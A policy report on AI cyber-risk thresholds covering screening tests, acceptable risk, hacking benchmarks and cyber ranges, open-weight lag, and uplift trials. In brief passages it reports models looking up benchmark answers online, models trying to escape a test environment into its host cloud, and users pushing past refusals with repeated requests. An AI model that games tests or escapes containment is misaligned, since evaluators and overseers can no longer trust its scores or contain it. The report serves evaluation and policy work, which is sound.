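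The comparison with nuclear material and germs is weaker for assigning the levels. A facility operator can weigh its plutonium, and a laboratory normally knows which organism it has ordered. Tarn learns what Heron can do only by testing it, and what it can do may change after release if someone builds better tools around it. Officials would have to revisit the level much more often than the Energy Department has to reweigh plutonium. Six months is enough to publish a scale, but probably not to develop reliable tests for all three kinds of risk at every level.

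### Fixed and moving lines

*Frontier AI Auditing* compares models with each other, so it does not have to choose a score. It counts a model or system as frontier if its performance is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". Nobody has to update this threshold as models improve, and it covers the leading companies even if the next serious danger is one that no official has thought of. This suits the paper's purpose of auditing how whole companies handle safety and security.

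The line works less well as a trigger for hacking tests. Suppose Heron is the best model in the world in January 2027. By February 2028, an equally capable model may be more than a year behind and so outside the definition, although it would still take over seven of the ten networks. A company might also build a model that was two years behind overall but better than any other at hacking. Regulators would need to choose how to measure "performance". They would also need to know about the best models that companies had built but not released, or they would count the year from the wrong date.

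Another comparison is marginal risk, or what a model adds to the tools attackers already have. It is a sensible way to decide what to do about Heron, but it is a flawed threshold that gets worse with each model release.

A threshold set relative to the best available model can miss a large increase in capability that happens in small steps. For example, a rule might apply only when a new model completes at least two more break-ins than the best one already available. If the best model today completes two, and companies then release models that complete three, four, five, six and seven in turn, none of them triggers the rule, even though the last completes more than three times as many break-ins as today's best. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

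Regulators can avoid this by fixing the baseline. Gupta and colleagues gave their control group a search engine but no AI model, so a later model would not look safer just because people had become used to an earlier one. But a fixed baseline also goes out of date. If hospitals repair their networks over the next two years, a test built on 2026 networks will flag models that could no longer do much harm. Officials should keep the harm and the accepted level of risk fixed, and update the simulated networks as real ones change.

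Governments can also use the two approaches at different stages. A fixed line should determine which models the government tests, because officials need to know what Heron can do even if a free model is nearly as good. Officials should compare Heron with existing tools later, when they decide whether to restrict it.

### Testing a model to learn whether to test it

Using a capability threshold to decide which models a law covers is circular, because someone has to test Heron to learn whether the law requires a test. The June order avoids this problem by letting developers ask the government whether a model qualifies, but this works only if a developer already suspects the answer and wants it confirmed.

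A short screening test can show which models need the full test without running the full test on all of them. Every model in a broad group takes the screening test, which is mostly automated, and only those that score high enough go on to the full test. The screening test might take a day, while the full test might take a team of specialists weeks.

Suppose 100 models take the screen and five of them are dangerous. The screen correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the harmless ones. On average, it catches 4.5 of the five dangerous models and wrongly flags 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones. Specialists then have 14 models to test instead of 100, and about two thirds of those are harmless. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations in total by May 2026, so it could manage 14 full tests but not 100.

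A false alarm takes up some weeks of a developer's time and some government staff time, but a miss could let a dangerous model go on sale with no further check. It therefore makes sense to lower the score at which the screen flags a model, so that it misses fewer dangerous models, even though it will flag more harmless ones. The second row below assumes a screen that catches 98% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones.

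| Screen | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Full tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time in both directions | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Lower pass mark | 4.9 | 0.1 | 28.5 | 33.4 |

The full test also misses some dangerous models. If it detects 90% of those that reach it, the first arrangement finds 4.05 of the five on average and misses 0.95, nearly one in five. The lower pass mark reduces the misses to 0.59, but the government has to pay for more than twice as many full tests. Officials cannot decide from statistics alone whether finding an extra 0.36 of a dangerous model on average justifies 19 more false alarms.

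Screening results also need labels that clearly distinguish preliminary signals from confirmed findings of risk, as Gupta and colleagues recommend. For example, a newspaper that reported all 14 flagged models in the first row of the table as dangerous would be wrong about most of them.

Someone still has to decide which 100 models to screen. A low compute threshold is the obvious choice, since a screen costs a developer so little that covering many harmless models doesn't matter much. Small distilled models could still fall below the threshold, so a law could also require the screen for any model, whatever its size, that matches a covered model on public tests of programming or hacking. That would catch some of the distilled models, provided someone had run the public tests on them.

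The developer would probably run the screen itself, at least at first, and would have an interest in passing. The government could repeat the screen on a random sample of the models that passed. In the first row, 86 models pass, of which 0.5 on average are dangerous, so a random sample of ten would contain only about 0.06 dangerous models on average. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find honest mistakes, but they are better at discouraging cheating, because a developer that reported a false score would face a roughly one-in-nine chance that officials repeated the test.

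### Who chooses the acceptable risk

Specialists could try to estimate or measure three of the numbers in the hospital calculation: how many gangs would attack, how often a takeover would become a disaster, and how often the model succeeded. But someone has to choose the limit of one disaster in ten years by deciding how much danger people should accept in return for what the models can do for them. If officials halved the limit to one disaster in twenty years, the threshold would fall from five takeovers in ten attempts to two and a half, and no experiment could show whether they were right.

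At present the companies mostly decide. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no law or current proposal makes developers address the risks adequately. It says that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years, with no outside standard to stop it. The group campaigns for binding rules, so it has a reason to describe the record harshly. But the SaferAI reviewers also found weakened commitments, and companies have an obvious incentive to relax a self-imposed limit that threatens a launch.

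In September 2026 ARI joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), asking that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would still draw on industry practice and independent experts, and would revise the standards in cycles. Government examiners would check compliance at first, and accredited private verifiers would help only once their market could resist capture by the companies they check.

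Companies have knowledge that officials need. Tarn's engineers know more about Heron than anyone in Washington, and they may see a dangerous ability months before a government test covers it. They should help design the tests and estimate the success rate. But their knowledge does not qualify them to decide how many hospital disasters are acceptable, since Tarn collects the revenue from a release and people outside the company bear much of the harm.

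The July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave much of this choice to private assessors. They would judge whether a developer achieves what the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", without a numerical limit such as one disaster in ten years. Two assessors could agree on every fact about a company and still reach opposite conclusions because one was more cautious.

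Government officials are a better choice than assessors, but their independence is not guaranteed. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) are reporting informally to a White House office, although CAISSI is nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department. An elected government has the right to decide how much risk to accept, but if the White House can privately influence a technical score, a political decision to release a popular model would look like a finding that the model was safe.

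British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put defining harms and acceptable risks first in their list of ten gaps. Legislators may find this hard, since few of them will want to vote for a number that implies some deaths. They are more likely to write a word like "acceptable" or "severe" into a statute and leave someone else to define it, which would repeat the weakness that the SaferAI reviewers found in the companies' plans.

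The legislature could define the harm and set the limit, and technical staff could turn these into a test and a cut-off score. All of this would be public except the test tasks. If officials later raised the cut-off from three to six, they would have to explain whether they now expected fewer gangs, better-protected hospitals or a more accurate test. They could not justify the change by deciding that one disaster in five years was acceptable, because the legislature would set that limit.

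## How a model's hacking ability is tested

Officials who want to turn a legal limit into a cut-off score can choose among several kinds of hacking test. In the cheapest, the model tries to solve a small puzzle, and in the most realistic, it tries to break into a simulated company. A model can do well on one test and badly on another, so which models a threshold covers can depend as much on the choice of test as on the cut-off.

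### Puzzles with a hidden answer

Capture-the-flag challenges come from hacking competitions. Testers give the model a small target, such as a website or a program, with a planted weakness and a secret piece of text (the flag) behind it. The model succeeds if it submits the flag. A computer can check the answer, so testers can easily run hundreds of attempts and report the share that succeed.

AISI has a suite of 96 such "narrow" tasks, sorted by how much experience a person would need to solve them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's comparison from July 2026, used 70 of them. Eighteen required the skills of someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 those of an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 those of a practitioner with up to ten years, and eight those of an expert with more. Each model had five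 attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert hacking task. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Decoder later reported a second set of AISI results on expert tasks, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. Mythos would have crossed a legal threshold of 70% on the first result but not on the second.

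Automatic scoring can credit a model that finds the flag without solving the puzzle. CAISI analysed the records of models attempting Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up answers online in three cases and o3 in one. It found no such cases among the other models it checked. The four cases would not change the overall results much, but they counted as successes until CAISI's staff examined how the models had reached the answers.

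Puzzles also don't test whether a model can join steps together. Suppose a model completes each step of a 32-step attack 95% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt. It would finish only 0.95^32 of its attempts, or about 19%. A real attacker can retry a failed step, but first has to notice that it failed. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, describes models that handle individual tasks well but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes.

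### Measuring difficulty in human hours

A score of 70% means little to a legislator who has not seen the tasks. Testers therefore also describe a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute does this for its narrow tasks. Staff timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They then ran each model on all the tasks to see how its success rate changed as the tasks got longer.

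The usual way to turn those results into a single figure is to fit a curve such as this one:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert time t, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that for Tarn's model Heron, h is 60 minutes and b is 1. Heron then completes half of the one-hour tasks and 80% of the 15-minute ones. Tarn could truthfully say that Heron handles one-hour tasks or 15-minute tasks, depending on how reliable Heron has to be.

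AISI uses the stricter 80% standard, and estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of tasks the best models could handle was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

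Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went far beyond that trend. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about five doublings, or 23 months at the February rate. Anthropic announced Mythos a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5, and Mythos completed all six of the suite's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The longest takes 12 hours, so the suite could not show whether Mythos could also complete tasks of 20 or 200 hours.

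The pace of progress is better established than the figure for any one model. Leaving out any single model changes the February estimate of the doubling time only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5 months, and the non-profit METR found a doubling time of 4.2 months in its own tests of software engineering. The figures for individual models are less certain because only a few experts have tried the six longest tasks, and models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. A legal threshold of "attacks that take an expert a week" would be easy to understand, but testers could not apply it using a suite with no tasks longer than 12 hours.

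### Flaws in real software

Testers can also replace the invented puzzles with real programs. In the simplest version, they give a model an old release of a program with a flaw that its developers have since fixed, and measure the share of such flaws the model finds. The fix serves as the answer key, so the test works only if the model hasn't already seen it. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes tests built from fixed flaws that were missing from the model's training data. Internet access can also spoil the test by letting the model look up the fix. CAISI gives an example of models looking up code in a programming test based on real past bugs.

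The answer key lists only flaws that people already know about. Suppose Heron searches 20 programs, finds 12 of the 20 known flaws and reports 50 other problems. It scores 12 out of 20 whether those 50 are all mistakes or include ten serious flaws that nobody had noticed, even though an attacker would be much more interested in those ten than in the 12 known ones.

Testers measure a model's ability to find new flaws by giving it current software and having specialists check what it reports. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* introduces the FrontierCyber tests, which use ordinary commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws and no set route to success. These tests are much closer to what real attackers do, but they are hard to score. If Heron finds nothing, the testers can't tell whether Heron is weak or the software is sound. They also have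 to warn the maker about any flaw it finds and keep the details secret until the flaw is fixed.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against any that were fully hardened, meaning set up to resist attack as well as possible. SecurityWeek adds that Astra found two previously unknown flaws on its own during one of OpenAI's tests, which was built around flaws others had recently disclosed.

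Some tests measure only how well a model can use a software flaw, which is often harder than finding one. Testers give the model a known flaw and ask for an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. Success is fairly easy to judge because testers can run the exploit on a test machine and see whether it works. They can also give partial credit for an exploit that crashes a program without taking control of it. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, get the exploit to a victim or avoid detection, so a high score is evidence of skill at only one part of an attack.

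OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of this kind. Astra scored only 39% when the company used a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may simply be more difficult, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. On a harder test called ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%.

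### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can carry out an attack without harming anyone. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and standard hacking tools, and must steal protected data from an internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, and would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours. A model can use up to 100 million tokens in a run, 40 times the limit for a narrow task.

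In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Since three attempts reached all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The three complete attacks would worry a defender, but officials who looked only at the average number of steps could underrate them.

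The number of steps completed is also a poor measure of progress. TechInformed notes that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialised knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half of the work.

Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial equipment, so the test provided almost no evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself. Any range with a fixed sequence has this problem, because a model that fails an early step can't be tested on the later ones.

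AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed both ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and AISI later reported three successes.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
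| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Both earlier ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They had planted weaknesses, nobody was defending them, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. In April it also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and promised harder ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* similarly calls for tests against active defenders.

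### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence body, reviewed the design. The network has three separate parts, for office work, administration and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the network's protections, including a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks.

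The designers planned no route through the network, so they did not know in advance whether one existed. AISI therefore could not give credit for steps along the way as it did in The Last Ones. Each model started with access to the network but no passwords. Testers gave it one goal, to take administrative control of the research part, and it had to prove success by recovering a particular secret.

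AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although more time or different instructions might have helped it.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5.3 hours and cost about $50. According to Zorz, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

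The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, and that it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Customers get a model that refuses many hacking requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help.

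Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff to watch for intruders and respond. The testers had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked any fixes issued from September onwards. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. A small network has fewer weak points but also takes less searching, so it is unclear whether its size made the test easier or harder.

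AISI also made an error in setting up the network, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The models still had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI treats them as having started with a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they could break in from the outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

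The error probably doesn't explain why the models performed so differently. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same range and made no progress, so an easier start was not enough by itself. AISI also left out some help, such as internet access and human guidance, and describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' ability.

AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical", the company's highest level for hacking. That level refers to attacks on "hardened targets", but Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into any fully hardened target. Both findings can be right, because Irregular tested real products and AISI tested a simulated company, and their defences differed. But if a law used the word "hardened" without listing the defences, a developer could choose whichever finding it preferred.

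### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

A government that tests a closed model, which customers can use only through its developer, also wants to know how soon people will be able to download a similar one. Testers usually answer this by matching a downloadable model to a closed model with similar scores and counting the months between their release dates.

How far one model lags behind another depends on the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on narrow tasks. On cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, released the previous November. It was four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on ranges. In 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

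CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. In its full assessment, CAISI added that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In May, CAISI (2026) had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind, but that figure covered general abilities and is not comparable with the estimates for hacking alone.

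The British and American institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) after the company released the model in July. According to TechInformed, the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 therefore did slightly better than Opus 4.6 had, which puts it no more than about five months behind by this measure.

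The gap was much wider on a set of 41 exploit-writing tasks. The Decoder reports that the leading American models produced full exploits in 20 of them and Kimi K3 in none. CAISI also tracks American and Chinese models on a scale based on Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by the strength of the opponents they beat. Both groups are improving, but the Chinese models still trail. A single rating makes the trend easy to follow, but it would not show that Kimi K3 could cross half of a weakly defended network yet could not write one complete exploit.

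On 16 October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a report from later that month on GLM 5.3, a newer Z.ai model. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before they send users the update, and GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This was easier than starting from nothing, because a published fix shows where the flaw is. Even so, an open-weight model could now write exploits for a widely used browser before users received the update.

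If the six-to-seven-month gap holds, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear around March or April 2027. This is a projection from past gaps, and AISI cautions that its estimate does not show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that began with Mythos. Price is unlikely to deter attackers. A full-length range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

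### When models reach the top of a test

A test can rank models only while some of them still fail parts of it. Suppose Heron and a much stronger model both take over all ten simulated hospital networks. A threshold of three would still work, because both models exceed it, but testers could not tell which model is more dangerous or by how much. If the law reserved its strictest duties for a level of ability beyond what this test can measure, no score on it could trigger them.

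Equal scores near the top of a test's range can also mislead people about a model's danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of tests. Both models scored close to 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, so a tie there could hide a real difference.

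Models have been reaching the top of tests very quickly. By February 2026 every leading model could solve AISI's basic puzzles. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower soon after the first version had failed, and by the summer the best models were completing The Last Ones in six or seven attempts out of ten. Zero Energy was beaten almost immediately, although AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

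Private testers had noticed the same thing earlier. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's AI agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. By the end of 2025, the company considered the public tests useless. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it benefits if customers distrust public scores, but AISI had a similar experience with its own private tests.

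Testers can keep a test useful by making it artificially harder for the model. AISI limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens, partly because success rates without the limit are too high for it to calculate a time measure. Results under the limit are useful for comparing models and following trends, but they are a bad basis for a safety threshold because a criminal with more money can use more tokens.

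Testers can also replace the tasks, but this changes what a score means. Suppose a law had applied to any model that scored at least 50% on ExploitBench. GPT-6 Astra would have been far above that threshold on the original version and below it on the version with recent flaws. Testers could run several models on both versions and adjust the threshold to match. They would have to do this before the models reached the top of the old version, because perfect scores would not show how the models differ.

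A third option is to measure the cost of a successful run. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time they finished a run, but the median cost fell from $429 to $168 and the median time from 42.6 hours to 15.4. Cost also indicates how many runs an attacker could afford. The imaginary gang in the hospital example, with its $10,000, could pay for 23 typical runs with the older model or 59 with the newer one. But a price cut would make a model look more dangerous without changing its ability, so officials would also need to record the tokens and time each run used.

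Harder ranges will help only if governments can build them fast enough. AISI needed five months for Zero Energy, while Trump's June order gave officials 60 days to produce a classified benchmark. More realistic tests also need stronger containment. Slater described models trying to break out of the test environment into the cloud system that hosted it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires a review of its compute thresholds only every two years. If a hacking threshold were reviewed on the same schedule, it could be tied for most of that time to a test that every leading model had already passed.

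## Why claims of cyber uplift are hard to verify

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network in every run, so it is plainly good at hacking. But that result doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed if criminals had the model, because criminals already have other models, ready-made hacking tools and each other's help. Cyber uplift is what a model adds to all of that:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with existing tools

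Suppose Tarn's model Heron raises a novice's chance of taking over a hospital network from 1% to 4%, and an expert's from 40% to 60%. The novice's chance rises fourfold, or by 3 percentage points, while the expert's rises 1.5-fold, or by 20 points. Tarn could truthfully publish whichever of these figures suited it. The number of takeovers Heron adds also depends on how many attackers there are. If novices and experts each made 1,000 attempts, Heron would add 30 takeovers by novices and 200 by experts. If 20,000 novices and 500 experts made one attempt each, it would add 600 by novices and 100 by experts.

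In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues at MIT (2026) prefer to use the ratio of people's performance with the model to their performance without it. If people succeed only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which the researchers treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. That makes sense if novices have no chance on their own. But if their chance is 5%, a group of 20 will have no successes about 36% of the time, and a single success in the group using the model would then trigger the warning. It is safer to publish both success rates and the number of people in each group.

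Neither the ratio nor the difference accounts for extra attempts. A gang that attacks one hospital a month and succeeds 40% of the time averages 0.4 takeovers a month. If Heron does the tedious work and lets the gang attack ten hospitals a month at the same success rate, the average rises to four, even though the uplift per attempt is zero.

### What a trial needs

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomized trial. To find out how much Heron would help the hospital gang, researchers would recruit people with ordinary computing skills and randomly assign them to work with Heron or with existing tools. If participants chose their own tools, the more skilled ones might prefer Heron, and their skill would look like uplift. Everyone would attack the same simulated hospital networks, since they could not attack real ones. The researchers would also choose the measure of success in advance,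 such as full control of a network within eight hours, so that nobody could later pick the one that looked best.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want the model to attempt the tasks alone. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time without Heron and 50% with it, while Heron alone succeeds 70% of the time. The novices are lowering Heron's success rate, and a trial that didn't test Heron alone would understate what a criminal could do by giving it one instruction and leaving it to work unattended.

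The number of people needed in each group, n, depends on the success rate without the model, p₀, and the success rate with it, p₁:

n = 13 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Using 13 gives the trial a 95% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend these levels.

| Success rate without and with the model | Ratio | Difference | People in each group |
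|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 4% | 4 | 3 points | About 700 |
| 10% and 28% | 2.8 | 18 points | About 117 |
| 40% and 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | About 156 |

Detecting the novices' fourfold rise would therefore take about 1,400 people, each attacking a network for up to a day.

Researchers disagree about how strict the statistics should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) accepts only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm for new claims, which would raise the numbers in the table by about half. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety work, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They are right when the decision is whether a model needs a closer look, since a false alarm then leads only to some extra testing. The stricter standard suits a decision to keep a model off the market.

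### The trials so far

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) tested 62 volunteers at Meta, half of them experts in offensive security. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine but no AI model, then an hour on a similar challenge with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may have helped them in the second hour, but some were short of time by then because the session ran into their meetings.

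RAND ran a randomized trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Half of the 157 participants had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the control group had no AI. The trial used three chains of tasks, each amounting to a complete attack. AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

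That result does not show that AI doesn't help. By the formula above, a comparison of two groups of 78 people can reliably detect only a difference of about 28 points or more when success rates are near the middle of the scale. The novices were only some of the 157 participants, so the difference among them would have to be even larger. An uplift of 18 points, which would alarm a hospital, could easily go undetected. Vaccaro and colleagues say that researchers who want to claim safety should instead test whether the effect is smaller than a limit set in advance.

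The trial also tested the models with their safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. A gang using a model without safeguards would have had an easier time.

Other studies disagree about who gains most. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) found that AI brought novices up to expert level at understanding unfamiliar programs, but that looking for security flaws was its worst use, because false alarms misled people. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did much better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The teams chose whether to use AI, so the contest can't show that AI caused the difference. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*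 (2026) found that, in another contest, people who knew little about hacking but were good at using AI earned competitive scores. "Novice" may therefore be too broad a category for a law to rely on.

Trials of cyber uplift are scarce partly because it is hard to recruit participants. For their study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to get 527 usable teams. A cyber trial also needs a working network for every participant, and measuring uplift to experts takes many hours from people who can earn good money elsewhere.

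The results go out of date quickly. RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, running Anthropic's models from early 2026. Participants in the trial had up to eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. RAND published this in June 2026, less than a month after publishing the trial. A legislator who read only the trial would have concluded that AI barely helps novices, even though anyone able to install the agent could already solve the harder challenges.

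Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, and running full trials only occasionally as a check. Researchers can't yet do this for hacking because only a handful of trials exist, too few to learn how scores relate to uplift.

### A control group that already has AI

Uplift also depends on which tools the control group may use. Suppose novices take over a network 5% of the time with a search engine, 45% with a free open-weight model, and 60% with Heron. Heron's uplift is then 55 percentage points over the search engine and 15 over the free model. The 55-point figure measures the danger AI has added altogether. Tarn will probably quote the 15-point figure, which measures only what releasing Heron would add now.

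Participants in a trial's control group may use AI even when the trial bans it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this among the threats to such trials, along with developers updating a model halfway through. Suppose the true success rates are 20% without AI and 60% with Heron, but 30% of the control group secretly use an equally good model. The control group then succeeds 32% of the time, and the measured uplift falls from 40 points to 28. People now use AI so routinely that researchers probably have to watch participants' screens to prevent this.

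### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with unusually specific claims. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. In an experiment on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, whereas the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

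The Firefox experiment compares two models and is good evidence that Mythos was much better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. The claim closest to showing uplift for people was that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a working exploit. But Carlini and colleagues did not report how many such attempts failed or how the same engineers did with Opus 4.6. Engineers at an AI company are also far from typical novices.

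Outsiders could check little of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. The team acknowledged that this made some claims difficult to verify and, as a partial remedy, published hashes of various undisclosed flaws and exploits. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the document, but once the document is public, anyone can confirm that it produces the same code. A match proves that Anthropic had the document in April, but it doesn't show whether the flaw is serious or how many searches found nothing.

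Governments had to react to Mythos before most of the evidence was public. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's makers. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August, more than two months after Trump signed his order on frontier models.

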